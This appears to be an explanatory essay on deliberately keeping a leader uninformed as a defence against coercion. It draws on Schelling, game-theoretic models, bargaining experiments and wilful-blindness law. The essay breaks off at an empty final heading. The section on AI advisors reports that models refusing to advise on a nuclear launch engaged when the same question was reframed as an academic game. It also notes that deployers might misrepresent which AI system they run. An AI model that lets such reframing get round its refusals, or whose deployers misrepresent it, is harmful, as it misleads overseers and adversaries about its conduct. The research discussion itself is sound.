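# Proving to an adversary that a leader has deliberately not been told

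## Deliberate ignorance as a bargaining move

Strategic ignorance means choosing not to know something because of how others will then act. Between states, it can serve as a defence against coercion. A threat works by giving its target a reason to yield, so a leader who does not know part of that reason may hold firm where a better-informed one would yield. If the opposing state thinks the leader secretly knows, however, it will make the threat anyway, so the leader's government would have to convince it that the leader really does not know. Where an AI system advises the leader, the government would also have to show which system it is running and that nobody has altered it.

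Suppose two states claim the same island, and one of them keeps a garrison there. Its rival is drafting an ultimatum that threatens to storm the island unless the garrison withdraws within two days. The rival would win the assault, but it does not think the island is worth the loss of ships and soldiers and the risk of a wider war, so it is counting on the ultimatum alone. The garrison has air-defence missiles for about a day of fighting, while the war plans assume a month's supply. The leader of the state holding the island would withdraw the garrison if they knew this, but would refuse if they trusted the plans, expecting the rival to avoid a long fight.

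The leader has deliberately not seen the missile count. A year earlier, when the depots were full and no crisis was expected, the leader ordered the staff to send every report on the garrison's stocks only to an advisor until any crisis over the island had passed. The advisor may be a person or an AI system, and its job is to inform the leader or recommend what to do. The rival's spies know both the count, which is the withheld fact, and the order, but they cannot tell whether the leader has seen the count anyway. If the leader has not seen it, the leader will probably refuse the ultimatum, and the rival will have to choose between an assault it does not want and backing down in public. In that case, the rival would do better not to send the ultimatum. If the leader has seen the count, the ultimatum should succeed.

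The story only works if the rival would prefer not to carry out its threat. Against a rival eager to storm the island, the leader's ignorance would only lead to the loss of the garrison. The rival must also be unable to inform the leader just by talking. It could put the missile count in the ultimatum, but the leader has grounds to discount the claim, because the rival would allege a shortage whether or not there was one. A photograph of the empty depot would be harder to discount. Finally, the order must cover good and bad reports alike and date from before the trouble began. Had the leader issued it last week, as the depots ran down, the order itself would have given the leader a strong hint of the shortage.

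### Schelling's argument

The classic statement of the idea is in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the American economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling wrote about situations that mix conflict with common interest. The island crisis is an example, because both states want the island and both would rather avoid the assault. In such situations, he argued, the power to constrain an opponent can come from constraining oneself, and someone facing a threat does not always benefit from full information and good communications.

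Schelling was most interested in threats to do something the threatener would rather not do. Once such a threat has failed to deter, carrying it out only adds damage on both sides. The threatener therefore has to bind itself beforehand, perhaps by staking its reputation, so that the target believes it will go through with the act. If the threatener can see, before it has bound itself, that the threat will not move the target, it has good reason not to make the threat. The target might therefore pretend to be too obstinate to heed a threat or unable to understand one. Schelling thought genuine ignorance, obstinacy or disbelief better still, because it may convince the threatener more than pretence would. Earlier in the same chapter he remarks that a true claim is easier to prove than a false one, since an honest person can call in a reputable doctor or open audited books. Ignorance is an awkward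 case for that rule, because a leader who does not know something has no comparable evidence to show.

Schelling warned that if genuine ignorance fails to persuade the threatener, and the threatener commits itself, both sides lose. In the island crisis, the rival sends its ultimatum because it is sure that the leader has peeked. The leader, who has not, refuses in good faith, and the assault goes ahead. Real ignorance is more dangerous here than pretended ignorance, because a leader who was only pretending could still back down on the last night. Schelling also pointed out that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the sender has already committed itself to the threat. The rival therefore has to learn of the leader's order, and believe in it, before committing itself to the ultimatum.

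Later in the book he states the general principle that genuine ignorance can be an advantage to a player if the opponent recognises it and takes it into account. He adds that this cannot happen in a game of pure conflict, where whatever one side gains the other loses.

Schelling's most vivid example is a line of soldiers sent to put down a riot. A mob can intimidate police who live in the neighbourhood, because a look or a shouted name is enough to convey what may happen to them afterwards. Soldiers from elsewhere are harder to reach. But Schelling saw that if a rioter wrongly thinks threats are getting through, he may make one, fail, and feel obliged to carry it out, which harms both sides. So the soldiers must also show that no message is arriving, by staying on the move, catching nobody's eye, not blushing at the jeers, and behaving as if they could not tell one rioter from another.

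The case is good evidence that ignorance needs to be displayed, but only weak evidence that a display proves ignorance, since a soldier with steady nerves who hears every word looks just like one who hears nothing. Schelling's example of a witness in custody is stronger because custody physically keeps messages out. Nobody can frighten the witness into false testimony if nobody can get instructions through on what to say. The witness may well guess that someone is angry, but cannot tell what lie would satisfy them.

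A recent experiment with AI models gives the argument some indirect support. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle as buyer and seller over cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice, for up to six rounds. Each side had a walk-away price, and the researchers varied who knew the other's. With all five models tested, the uninformed party did better, contrary to the standard theory that a better-informed party will take most of the gains. When only the seller knew both prices, the buyer's share of the gains exceeded the seller's by 17 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. When only the buyer knew both, the seller's share was larger by 25 to 36 points. The uninformed side opened with an offer beyond the other's walk-away price in about two thirds of trials, compared with 5 to 7% when both sides knew both prices, and the informed side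 conceded more than it otherwise would. *Used Car Salesbots?* compares the ignorance to a commitment to a tough position, citing Schelling.

The comparison has limits. The researchers imposed the ignorance, so nobody had to prove it, and nobody was making threats. The informed models seem to have softened their demands because they knew a deal was available, which is different from recognising that the opponent could not be swayed. The same model also played both sides in each trial, and a smaller model that the team used for further training did not show the effect. But on the island too, a party that does not know how weak its position is may hold out for more.

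### Ignorance of a fact, of a move and of a threat

In the island crisis, the leader receives and understands the ultimatum but doesn't know one fact that would have changed the answer. The rival has to believe that this fact never reached the leader, even though thousands of others did.

A leader might instead be ignorant of the rival's move. Schelling describes two drivers heading for a collision, one of whom speeds up until stopping is impossible. The other driver then has to yield, but only if he realises what has happened. Similarly, a rival might irrevocably order its fleet to sail on Thursday unless the garrison has left. The order would put heavy pressure on the leader, but only if the leader could learn of it, so a rival that believed the leader could not would gain nothing by committing itself. This ignorance would be very dangerous for the leader, because a state that cannot see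 the rival's fleet prepare also cannot see a surprise attack coming. It is hard to imagine a general staff agreeing to this for long.

To be ignorant of a threat, a leader must never receive it. A kidnapper who cannot reach the family cannot collect a ransom, and Schelling made the perhaps impractical suggestion of a law that would confine a victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred. He also thought that cutting off communication could deter a threat even when everyone could see why the target had done it. But a leader who cannot be reached also misses offers and ceasefire proposals. And the rival can read its ultimatum out on television, so the isolation would have to cover much more than the telephone. An outsider might at least be able to observe physical isolation, whereas a gap in a leader's reading leaves no outward sign.

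### Bluffing, secrecy and deniability

A leader who has read the missile count but claims not to have is bluffing. The rival may be unable to tell this bluff from real ignorance until the ultimatum expires, and most of the difficulty of proving ignorance comes from this.

The leader in the island crisis needs the rival to see that the leader lacks certain information. A government keeping an ordinary secret tries to stop its rival from learning something, and usually hopes the rival won't suspect there is anything to learn. Economists build the leader's kind of openness into their models. *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2025) studies people who can publicly refuse to look at information meant for them. It shows that if someone decides what information to provide without considering that the recipients may decline it, the outcome can be far from the one intended,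 even when the aim was to make the recipients as well off as possible.

Deniability is the easiest of these practices to confuse with strategic ignorance, since it too can leave a leader uninformed. A U.S. Senate committee that investigated CIA assassination plots in 1975 found that "plausible denial" began as a way to hide American involvement in covert operations and grew into a way to mask the decisions of presidents and their senior staff. Subordinates failed to inform their superiors fully about operations so that the superiors could deny them. Some of those superiors may really not have known, but the purpose was to escape blame afterwards, and doubt about what they knew was enough for that. A leader who wants to deter a threat has to remove the adversary's doubt before the threat is made. Past use of deniability makes this harder, because it gives a government's rivals good reason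 to treat "nobody told the leader" as a stock denial.

### Commitment, and what an AI advisor adds

The leader's order is an attempt at commitment, meant to remove or penalise the leader's own option of finding out later. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that going back is either impossible or costly, and calls it credible when others believe that the actor will follow through.

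Schelling gives an example of each sort. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so a seller who sees the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet is weak because the seller can pay the third party to call it off. The secret ballot is firmer because it leaves voters no way to prove how they voted. Secrecy has to be mandatory, since a bully could still use threats to demand proof from a voter who was merely allowed to keep the vote secret.

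The order about the missile reports resembles the bet more than the ballot. The advisor holds the reports, and the leader can release the advisor from the order with one telephone call. The leader will be most tempted to call on the night the ultimatum arrives. If the leader calls and still claims not to know, that is secret learning. The leader cannot undo it because, as Schelling observed, no player can persuasively commit himself to forget.

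*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) addresses the related problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper does not discuss ignorance, but two of its points apply here. First, a public promise binds only if even the most tempted leader would lose more than they gained by breaking it. In the island crisis, a quick look would save a garrison, and the leader would lose something only if somebody found out. Second, a signal of good intentions can fail because intentions change, as do the people in office. A leader who meant the order a year ago may not mean it now, and a successor may never have meant it. Both points favour removing the option to look, rather than only punishing its use.

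An AI advisor looks useful for proving that a leader has not been told something. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that an AI system could credibly commit to erasing private information, which people and organisations cannot reliably do. A government could let such a system read the stock reports and answer the leader's other questions, but withhold the missile count. This resembles Schelling's idea that it can be rational to hand a decision to an agent whose known character makes its response predictable.

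But the rival must then believe both that the leader does not know and that the advisor has a fixed configuration, meaning that its model, instructions and permissions were set in advance and stay the same throughout the crisis. Replacing a human aide takes a dismissal, which people tend to notice, but changing an AI system's instructions may take only one edited line. That line could tell the system to release the reports, or to start recommending withdrawal whenever stocks run low, in which case the leader would soon work out that they were low.

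Small changes of this kind can matter a great deal. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland, and their rate of escalation rose from 10.7% to 28.6% when the scenario's wording stressed coercion. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), models advised the only nuclear-armed side in a fictional crisis. Several refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch, but all nine engaged when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. Both experiments used invented crises, and a government's own system might be steadier, but the results suggest that a rival can learn little about a model's advice from its name. The rival can't be sure of the name either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that whoever deploys an AI agent might claim to run one kind while using another.

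Locking the advisor firmly enough to satisfy the rival is also dangerous. According to the same work, some commitments made through AI may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene. If the rival misjudges the leader and sends the ultimatum anyway, an advisor that nobody can alter will keep withholding the one number the leader might have used to get the garrison out.

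## Why ignorance must be seen by the rival to be worth anything

The leader's order about the missile reports protects the garrison only if the rival believes the leader has obeyed it. A small game with invented payoffs shows how strong that belief has to be and why the rival will be slow to form it.

### A crisis game

Suppose the depots are low and the rival knows it. The rival decides whether to send its ultimatum, and if it does, it must attack should the leader refuse. The leader either has or hasn't seen the missile count. Higher numbers mean a better outcome for that side.

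| | The leader is ignorant | The leader is informed |
|---|---|---|
| The rival does not threaten | Rival 0, leader 0 | Rival 0, leader 1 |
| The rival threatens | Rival −6, leader −6 (war) | Rival 4, leader −3 (the leader concedes) |

Without a threat, an informed leader does slightly better than an ignorant one, because a leader who knows the depots are low can refill them.

The rival gains 4 from a threat if the leader is informed and loses 6 if the leader is ignorant. If the rival believes the leader is ignorant with probability p, it expects 4(1 − p) − 6p, or 4 − 10p, from a threat. It gets 0 from making no threat, so it threatens whenever p is below 0.4.

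So the leader can deter the rival by convincing it that the chance of ignorance is a little over 40%. This threshold equals the rival's gain from a concession divided by the sum of that gain and its loss from a war, so the leader needs stronger proof against a rival that would lose less from war. The threshold falls to 20% if the rival would lose 16 from a war instead of 6, and rises to 80% if it would lose only 1.

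Now suppose the rival can see whether the leader knows the count. If the leader doesn't know it, the rival makes no threat and the leader gets 0. If the leader knows it, the rival makes a threat, and the leader concedes and gets −3. Visible ignorance is therefore worth 3 to the leader.

If the rival cannot see what the leader knows, the leader does better by looking, whatever the rival does. Looking gives the leader −3 instead of −6 when there is a threat, and 1 instead of 0 when there is not. The leader does not know in advance that the depots are low, but that hardly weakens the temptation to look, because an unseen look leaves the leader no worse off if the depots turn out to be full.

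The rival can work all this out as easily as the leader can. It concludes that the leader has almost certainly looked, puts p close to zero and sends the ultimatum. The leader expects this, so he looks and concedes. He ends up with −3, the same as if there had been no order. A leader who obeys the order does even worse and gets the war. Ignorance therefore doesn't work if the rival cannot see it, because a sensible leader would look anyway and a sensible rival would expect that.

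The table also shows why the rival has little reason to believe a leader who claims not to know the count. The leader's highest number, 1, comes from knowing the count while the rival thinks the leader doesn't. Both informed and ignorant leaders want the rival to think they are ignorant, so both will say they are.

The rival must see beforehand that the leader is ignorant and cannot end that ignorance during the crisis, or can do so only under a heavy penalty. Suppose the rival is sure the leader has not looked yet, but the leader can still telephone the advisor once the ultimatum arrives. The leader gets −3 by calling and −6 by not calling, so the rival can expect the call and threaten anyway. On the scale of the table, a penalty for looking would have to exceed 3 to stop the call. If the leader had only a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed 30, five times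 the leader's loss from the war. Few laws or staff rules could threaten a head of government with a penalty that large.

The game simplifies in the leader's favour by leaving out what an ultimatum could reveal. If the rival would send one only when the depots were low, the leader could infer from it that they were low. An ignorant leader keeps trusting the war plans only if the rival might have made the same threat when the depots were full.

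### Where the harm from knowing comes from

Having more information can't hurt someone who decides alone, because they can always ignore it, but it can hurt when other people are involved.

The game theorist Abraham Neyman argued in *The Positive Value of Information* (1991) that the usual way of showing that ignorance can help a player is misleading, because it compares two separate games, one where the player is informed and one where the player is not. In each game, everybody knows whether the player is informed. Moving from one game to the other therefore changes both what the player knows and what everyone else believes about that player. Neyman held that a proper comparison has to place both situations inside one larger game, in which the others may be unsure which situation they are in. He then showed that if one player's information improves and nobody else's changes, that player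 cannot be worse off in equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

In the crisis game, if the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the leader is ignorant, it threatens, and an informed leader gets −3 while an ignorant one gets −6. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it holds back, and an informed leader gets 1 while an ignorant one gets 0. The leader is better off knowing in both cases. The 3-point gain from visible ignorance came entirely from raising the rival's estimate above 40%, and a leader who could do that while staying informed would do even better.

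*Strategically Acting on Information* (2024) describes a similar reversal in economic work on espionage. As on the island, the value of the information depends on who knows about it. A firm considering entering a market spies on the incumbent. If both firms know how accurate the spying is, the incumbent benefits from it, and benefits more as the accuracy rises. But if only the spying firm knows the accuracy, better spying helps the spying firm.

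There are also games in which nobody has any reason to want ignorance. In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003) identified a general class of them. In these games, once the players have the information, only one set of payoffs is Pareto-efficient, so one result is the best available for everybody at once. They proved that this result is an equilibrium and that no equilibrium with less information can give any player more.

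A crew trying to find its way out of a storm might agree on which outcome is best, but the island's two governments do not. When the leader is informed, peace gives the rival 0 and the leader 1, while a concession gives the rival 4 and the leader −3. The leader prefers peace and the rival prefers the concession, so the theorem does not guarantee that information will help the leader. Ignorance is useful to a leader only where the two sides disagree about which outcome is best, and in those cases the rival has good reason to doubt what the leader says.

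### The same ignorance, seen and unseen

Two models of a buyer and a seller quantify the difference that visibility makes. In both, the seller has no use for the object being sold and names a single take-it-or-leave-it price. The object's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer doesn't know this value at first but can learn it before hearing the price.

If the buyer learns the value exactly, the buyer accepts a price of p with probability 1 − p. The seller's expected revenue, p(1 − p), is highest at a price of 0.5, which gives the seller 0.25 and the buyer 0.125 on average. If the buyer learns nothing and the seller knows it, the buyer will pay anything up to the average value of 0.5, so the seller charges 0.5 and the buyer gains nothing on average.

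Partial ignorance can serve the buyer much better than either. *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing* (Roesler and Szentes, 2017) shows which kind is best when the seller knows how the buyer learns but not what the buyer found. The buyer could, for example, run a test that gives a rough estimate of the value. The best test produces estimates between about 0.2 and 0.87, and the chance of an estimate at or above any price p in that range is roughly 0.2/p. The seller then expects to take p × 0.2/p, or about 0.2, at every price in the range, and so loses nothing by charging the lowest, about 0.2037. The buyer always accepts and gains about 0.3 on average, more than twice the 0.125 that full information would bring.

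In this model, the buyer uses the test only to bring the price down and always buys, even when the object is worth less than the price. That happens about one time in five, and a buyer who secretly learned the exact value could refuse on those occasions. The average saving would be 0.2037²/2, or about 0.02. This secret look is the buyer's version of the telephone call to the advisor. If the seller came to expect fully informed buyers, the price would go back up to 0.5 and the buyer would lose about 0.17, more than eight times the saving from the secret look.

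*Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) removes the assumption that the seller can observe the buyer's learning. The seller must guess what the buyer has found out, and in equilibrium the guess must be right. The price must therefore leave the buyer with no wish to learn more. When learning is free, this is true only if the buyer's test already shows whether the value is above or below the price, because nothing else matters to the decision to buy.

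With the test from the earlier model, a price of 0.2037 fails this condition, since the buyer would still want to know whether the object is worth at least that much. A price of about 0.715 meets it. The seller earns the same at either price, so is willing to charge 0.715, as the equilibrium requires. The buyer now buys less than a third of the time and gains just over 0.04. The seller still earns only about 0.2, so the buyer's loss comes from sales that no longer happen and does not go to the seller.

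| What the buyer learns | Can the seller see how the buyer learns? | Price | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Everything | Yes or no | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| The partial test | Yes | about 0.2 | about 0.3 | about 0.2 |
| The partial test | No | about 0.715 | just over 0.04 | about 0.2 |

The bottom row shows the worst of several equilibria that can arise when learning is free and the seller cannot see it. In the best one, the buyer learns everything. Ravid and colleagues prove that the price is never below 0.5 in these equilibria, so the buyer never gains more than 0.125. Partial ignorance that the seller cannot see therefore has no advantage over knowing everything, and may leave the buyer far worse off.

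The paper's main result is that the worst case is also the one to expect if learning costs the buyer anything, however little. Suppose the seller charged one fixed price. The buyer would pay only for a yes-or-no answer on whether to buy, and so would end up with one of two possible estimates of the good's value. The seller would set the price equal to one of those estimates. The buyer would always buy at the lower price and would gain nothing from buying at the higher one, so learning would not be worth paying for in either case. In any equilibrium where the buyer learns, the seller must therefore vary the price unpredictably. A seller will do that only if all the prices in use earn the same, which is the special property of the partial test. As the cost of learning shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the bottom row of the table.

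Neither model contains a threat, and a seller who misjudges the buyer loses a sale rather than a fleet. The seller also doesn't know what the object is worth to the buyer, whereas the rival knows the missile count. The models' numbers therefore don't apply to a crisis. Their reasoning carries over better, because in both settings the stronger side sets its price or threat according to what it expects the other side to do in private. The models also suggest that a leader might do better with a rough idea of the garrison's stocks than with none, provided that the rival could see how rough it was. On the island, however, very little would change if looking slightly reduced the leader's payoff, because a secret look is worth at least 1 to the leader.

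### Refusing in public

Taneva and Wiseman's recent model of public refusal assumes that everybody sees whether a person has chosen to look and that nobody can take the choice back. They point out that without those assumptions, looking would be weakly dominant, since it could never do worse than refusing and might do better. Their results describe what happens once people can refuse in public, but leave open how anyone could prove a refusal to a suspicious opponent.

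In the paper's opening example, a government agency wants to buy an internet connection. It needs one of two technical solutions, and a bidder could work out which from the agency's report on its own operations. A small company can invest in either solution in advance, or in neither. A large company, which will not make a special investment, can bid high or low. If both read the report, the small company invests in the right solution, the large company bids low to compete, and each gets a payoff of 1. If the large company can see that the small one has not read the report, it knows the small company won't risk investing blindly. Both then bid high, and each gets 2, at the agency's expense.

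With the same payoffs, if the small company secretly read the report while the large one still believed it was ignorant, it could invest correctly, face a high bid from its competitor and get 3, while the large company would get nothing. Once the large company suspects this, it will bid low, and the small company will get only 1 again. Taneva and Wiseman suggest that the small company could prove its ignorance by submitting its bid before the report comes out. A leader cannot easily do the same, because the reply to an ultimatum normally comes after the ultimatum, and by then the advisor has had the count for months.

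When a leader publicly refuses to open a message, everyone knows that the leader is uninformed, and everyone knows that the others know it too. Taneva and Wiseman show that whoever supplies the information, here the advisor, generally can't produce the same effect by sometimes sending an empty message, because the other players can't tell that it was empty.

On the island, the advisor presumably gives the leader a folder of reports every morning with the missile count left out. From outside, that folder looks the same as a complete one. The leader could refuse the whole folder in front of witnesses, but would then also miss the reports on the weather, the rival's fleet and the negotiations.

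Taneva and Wiseman also prove that the freedom to refuse information can leave everyone worse off. To keep people from refusing, the supplier may have to change what it tells them, making looking more rewarding or refusal more painful. People then act on information chosen partly to hold their attention. A general staff that feared its leader would stop reading its reports might well start writing them partly to keep the leader's attention.

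### What people do in experiments

All of this assumes that people can work out when ignorance helps them. Poulsen and Roos (2009) tested this in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* with 254 participants at the University of Copenhagen. Two players, A and B, had to divide 100 points. A demanded a number of points, then B did. If the demands totalled 100 or less, each player got what they had demanded. Otherwise, both got nothing.

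In one version, B chose at the start whether to see A's demand before answering, and A learned which choice B had made. If B chose to see it, A could demand 99 and B's best response was to take the last point. If A knew B had chosen not to see it, demanding 99 would probably leave both with nothing, and an even split was the natural solution. In a second version, B also chose at the start, but A did not learn which choice B had made. In a third, B chose only after A had made a demand, and in a fourth, B always saw the demand. Each participant played one version for 15 rounds, with a new random partner each round.

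When A could observe the choice, B avoided the information in 70.7% of cases on average, compared with 18.2% when A could not observe it and 11.2% when B chose after A's demand. By the later rounds, the last two groups behaved alike, as the theory predicts. For a leader, this means that a private decision to stay uninformed, made a year before the crisis, is worth no more than one made on the night the ultimatum arrives if the rival sees neither.

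Not looking helped B only when A could see it. When A saw that B had not looked, A asked for exactly 50 in about nine cases out of ten, and B earned 46.3 points on average. When A saw that B had looked, A asked for about 63 and B earned 31.2. When A could not see B's choice, A asked for about 60 whether or not B had looked. The few Bs who still refused to look mostly asked for around half, so the demands often clashed, a harmless version of the disaster Schelling warned about. These Bs earned 21.4 points, against 33.7 for those who looked, and the As paired with them earned about half as much as usual.

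People needed practice to see the value of visible ignorance. In the first rounds fewer than 40% of Bs chose it, but by the end more than 85% did. Poulsen and Roos found signs that the Bs learned from their own earnings and also came to understand the game better. When A could not observe the choice, most Bs chose to look from the start. A government in its first crisis of this kind is like a B in the first rounds. It may well fail to see why its leader should stay ignorant, but it will easily see the appeal of looking in secret.

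The experiment is strong evidence for the effect of visibility, because the two main versions differed only in whether A learned of B's choice. But a computer reported that choice truthfully and made it binding, so B never faced the leader's hardest problem. B was also ignorant of A's move rather than of a fact like the missile count. And informed Bs yielded less often than the theory implies. In the version where B always saw the demand, about a third of Bs asked for more than was left when A demanded 70, and 70% did so when A demanded 80, which gave both players nothing. Visible ignorance was therefore worth about 15 points to B, rather than the roughly 49 that the theory implies. An informed leader might also refuse an insulting ultimatum, even if refusing did serious harm, and to that extent needs ignorance less.

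Jamison and Karlan (2008), in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, studied ignorance of facts using an auction with 124 participants in Berkeley. Two bidders competed for an imaginary piece of art. Each had a set value for it, and the higher bidder won and kept the difference between that value and the bid. Bidders who did not know each other's values made larger profits than bidders who did, as theory predicts. Yet when asked beforehand which they preferred, about half chose to have the values disclosed and were willing to pay for it. People who disliked gambles with unknown odds were more likely to want the disclosure.

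In that auction both bidders learned the values or neither did, so nobody was secretly looking. The result still gives a rival another reason to doubt that a head of government has left the missile count unread for a year. The crisis game assumes that leaders look only because looking is to their advantage, but many people apparently want to know even when it costs them money.

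## Whether a rival gives way to ignorance that was chosen

The leader's year-old order about the stock reports would help convince the rival that the leader has not seen the missile count, but it would also show that the leader planned not to see it. The planning makes no difference in the crisis game, because the rival loses 6 in a war whatever the reason for the leader's ignorance. But a government that felt tricked might refuse to give way, either out of anger or to discourage others from trying the same thing.

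### Bargaining with someone who chose not to know

Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, ran an experiment with 592 participants in Cologne to test how people respond to chosen ignorance. A proposer offered one of two options to a responder, and if the responder rejected it, both got nothing. Option A always paid the proposer €6 and option B €4. The responder's share depended on a random draw. Half the time, A paid the responder €5 and B paid €1, and otherwise these amounts were reversed. The unfavourable offer is A in the reversed case, which gave the proposer €6 and the responder only €1.

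The responder always knew the draw. In two versions of the experiment, the researchers decided whether the proposer knew it too, and in the other three, the proposer could choose to see it for free. Each pair played once, anonymously. Responders said whether they would accept each option before learning which one they had been offered, so the figures include answers to offers that nobody made.

| What the responder knew | Responders accepting the unfavourable offer |
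|---|---|
| The researchers had kept the proposer ignorant | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| The researchers had informed the proposer | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| The proposer had chosen not to look | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| The proposer was ignorant, perhaps by choice | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| The proposer had chosen to look | 22 of 55 (40%) |
| The proposer could have looked, but may not have | 8 of 16 (50%) |

The 68% comes from a version in which attempts to look failed half the time, so a responder facing an ignorant proposer could not tell whether the proposer had tried to look. The 40% combines two versions that had the same rate, 14 of 35 and 8 of 20.

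Choosing ignorance, rather than having it imposed, seems to have made acceptance much less likely. Acceptance was 94% when the researchers imposed the ignorance and 58% when the proposer chose it, which is no better than the 69% for proposers whom the researchers had informed. Chosen ignorance seems useful only in comparison with choosing to look, where acceptance was 40%. Apparently the chance to stay ignorant made it seem worse to look and then make the unfavourable offer anyway.

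Most of these differences are statistically weak. The gap between 94% and 69% has a p-value of 0.077 on a one-sided test, which means chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in thirteen. On two-sided tests, the p-value is 0.33 for 58% against 40%, 0.08 for 68% against 40%, and about 0.06 for 94% against 58%. The gap between 68% and 58% is not significant either. The responders' answers to a hypothetical question are better evidence that they cared whether the proposer had looked. Of the 35 whose proposer had looked and found that interests clashed, 14 accepted the unfavourable offer, but 21 said they would have accepted it from a proposer who had not looked (p = 0.016).

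Even so, chosen ignorance did not clearly raise proposers' earnings. Given how often responders accepted offers when they knew whether the proposer had chosen to look, a proposer who stayed ignorant and always offered A would earn €4.75 on average, while one who looked and offered whichever option suited the responder would earn €5. When responders could not tell whether ignorance was chosen, ignorant proposers earned more, averaging €5.20 against €4.83 for those who had seen the draw (p = 0.045). A leader cannot easily hide that the ignorance was chosen, because the order that helps to prove it is the leader's own.

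But the Cologne experiment tests only part of the leader's problem. A proposer's ignorance worked as an excuse. The offer was already fixed when the responder answered, so the responder was judging only how badly the proposer had behaved. The leader's ignorance is meant to change what the leader will do, and a rival may find the excuse contemptible and still expect the leader to refuse the ultimatum. Punishment was also cheap in Cologne, where a responder gave up €1 to take €6 from the proposer, whereas a rival who refused to give way to the leader would face a war.

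Two other experiments are closer to the island in this respect. In Poulsen and Roos's experiment, where ignorance affected what a player could safely demand, most opponents settled for half even though they knew the player had chosen not to look. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) showed pairs of participants two games and let each person decide, at no cost, whether to learn which one they were about to play. Here too, each player learned of the other's decision before play began. In one setting the players' interests coincided in both games, in another they conflicted in both, and a third setting had one game of each kind.

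Kandel and colleagues found that participants recognised that giving up information could lead the other player to cooperate more, and that they gave it up as the theory predicts rational players would. So people do not generally expect chosen ignorance to backfire, at least in games like these. The Cologne proposers were more divided. Of the 23 who chose ignorance when the responder would know of it, 19 expected the responder to accept the unfavourable offer. Of the 72 who looked, only 26 thought the responder would have accepted it if they had stayed ignorant.

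Other governments will judge the leader too. In an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, an uninvolved third person could punish someone who had divided money unfairly. They punished an unfair result less if the divider had avoided finding out what the receiver would get. An ally or neutral state might likewise blame a leader less for stumbling into a war than for choosing one knowing the missile count.

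### Earning trust by not looking

The other side sometimes welcomes a choice not to look. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak modelled this as an "envelope game" in *Cooperate without looking* (2015). In each round, a player receives a sealed envelope stating how much she would gain by betraying her partner. She can open it or leave it sealed, and then she cooperates or betrays. The partner sees both choices and decides whether to end the relationship. If he stays, another round follows with a fixed probability.

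Suppose cooperating earns her 1 each round and there is an 80% chance of another round, so lasting cooperation is worth 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5. Betraying him earns her 2 four times out of five and 10 the rest of the time, an average of 3.6. If her partner lets her open the envelope, she will betray him whenever she finds a 10, because 10 is more than 5. If he leaves anyone who opens it, she does best to keep it sealed and cooperate, because 5 is more than the average of 3.6. Not looking can therefore sustain cooperation that looking would destroy when the value of the relationship lies between the average temptation and the largest one.

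Choosing not to look can secure cooperation even in a single encounter. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) analyses an encounter in which the partner sees whether the player has checked how strong her temptation to betray him is, then decides whether to deal with her. Suppose she gets 3 from cooperating, 1 from betraying when the temptation is weak and 5 when it is strong, while the partner gains 1 from cooperation and loses 9 from a betrayal under strong temptation. If weak temptations come up less than half the time, she would betray him even without looking, so he refuses to deal. If they come up at least nine times in ten, he will risk dealing with someone who has looked. Between these limits, she chooses not to look, he deals with her and she cooperates.

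The evidence that people reason this way is shaky. An experiment published in 2016 found that observers put more trust in people who helped others without first checking the cost. But FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, which failed. That attempt was part of a project reported in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), which replicated 54% of the studies it repeated.

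The comparison with the island also fails in an important way. The partner in the envelope game wants the envelope to stay sealed, because the other player might betray him after opening it. The rival would much prefer the leader to read the missile count, so it has no reason to reward the leader for not reading it. It might see more merit in an order that also kept the leader from learning when the rival is weak. A leader who never hears that the rival's fleet is in dock for repairs is less tempted to strike first. This extends the model from partners to enemies, and a general staff would probably object strongly to such an order.

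### Wilful blindness in law

Courts have long dealt with people who avoid knowledge on purpose, such as a courier who chooses not to look inside a suitcase. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can treat such a person as if they had known.

In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, using one bought in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings. The subsidiary then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not mention the copying. The Court found that the subsidiary met both conditions and treated it as having known that its fryers infringed the patent.

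The leader's order was plainly a deliberate step, but the leader did not believe a shortage was highly probable when giving it, because the depots were full and nobody expected a crisis. The leader might later infer a shortage from the ultimatum itself. Continuing to avoid the reports would then start to resemble the conduct in *Global-Tech*, though the ignorance would also be losing its strategic value.

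A rival that borrowed the legal rule, and announced that it would treat a leader who chose ignorance as one who knows, would still have to predict what the leader will do next. A judge assigns blame for something that has already happened, and treating the defendant as informed does not change what the defendant did. But if the rival treats an ignorant leader as informed and sends the ultimatum, the leader still refuses, and the rival gets the war it did not want.

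### A policy of never rewarding chosen ignorance

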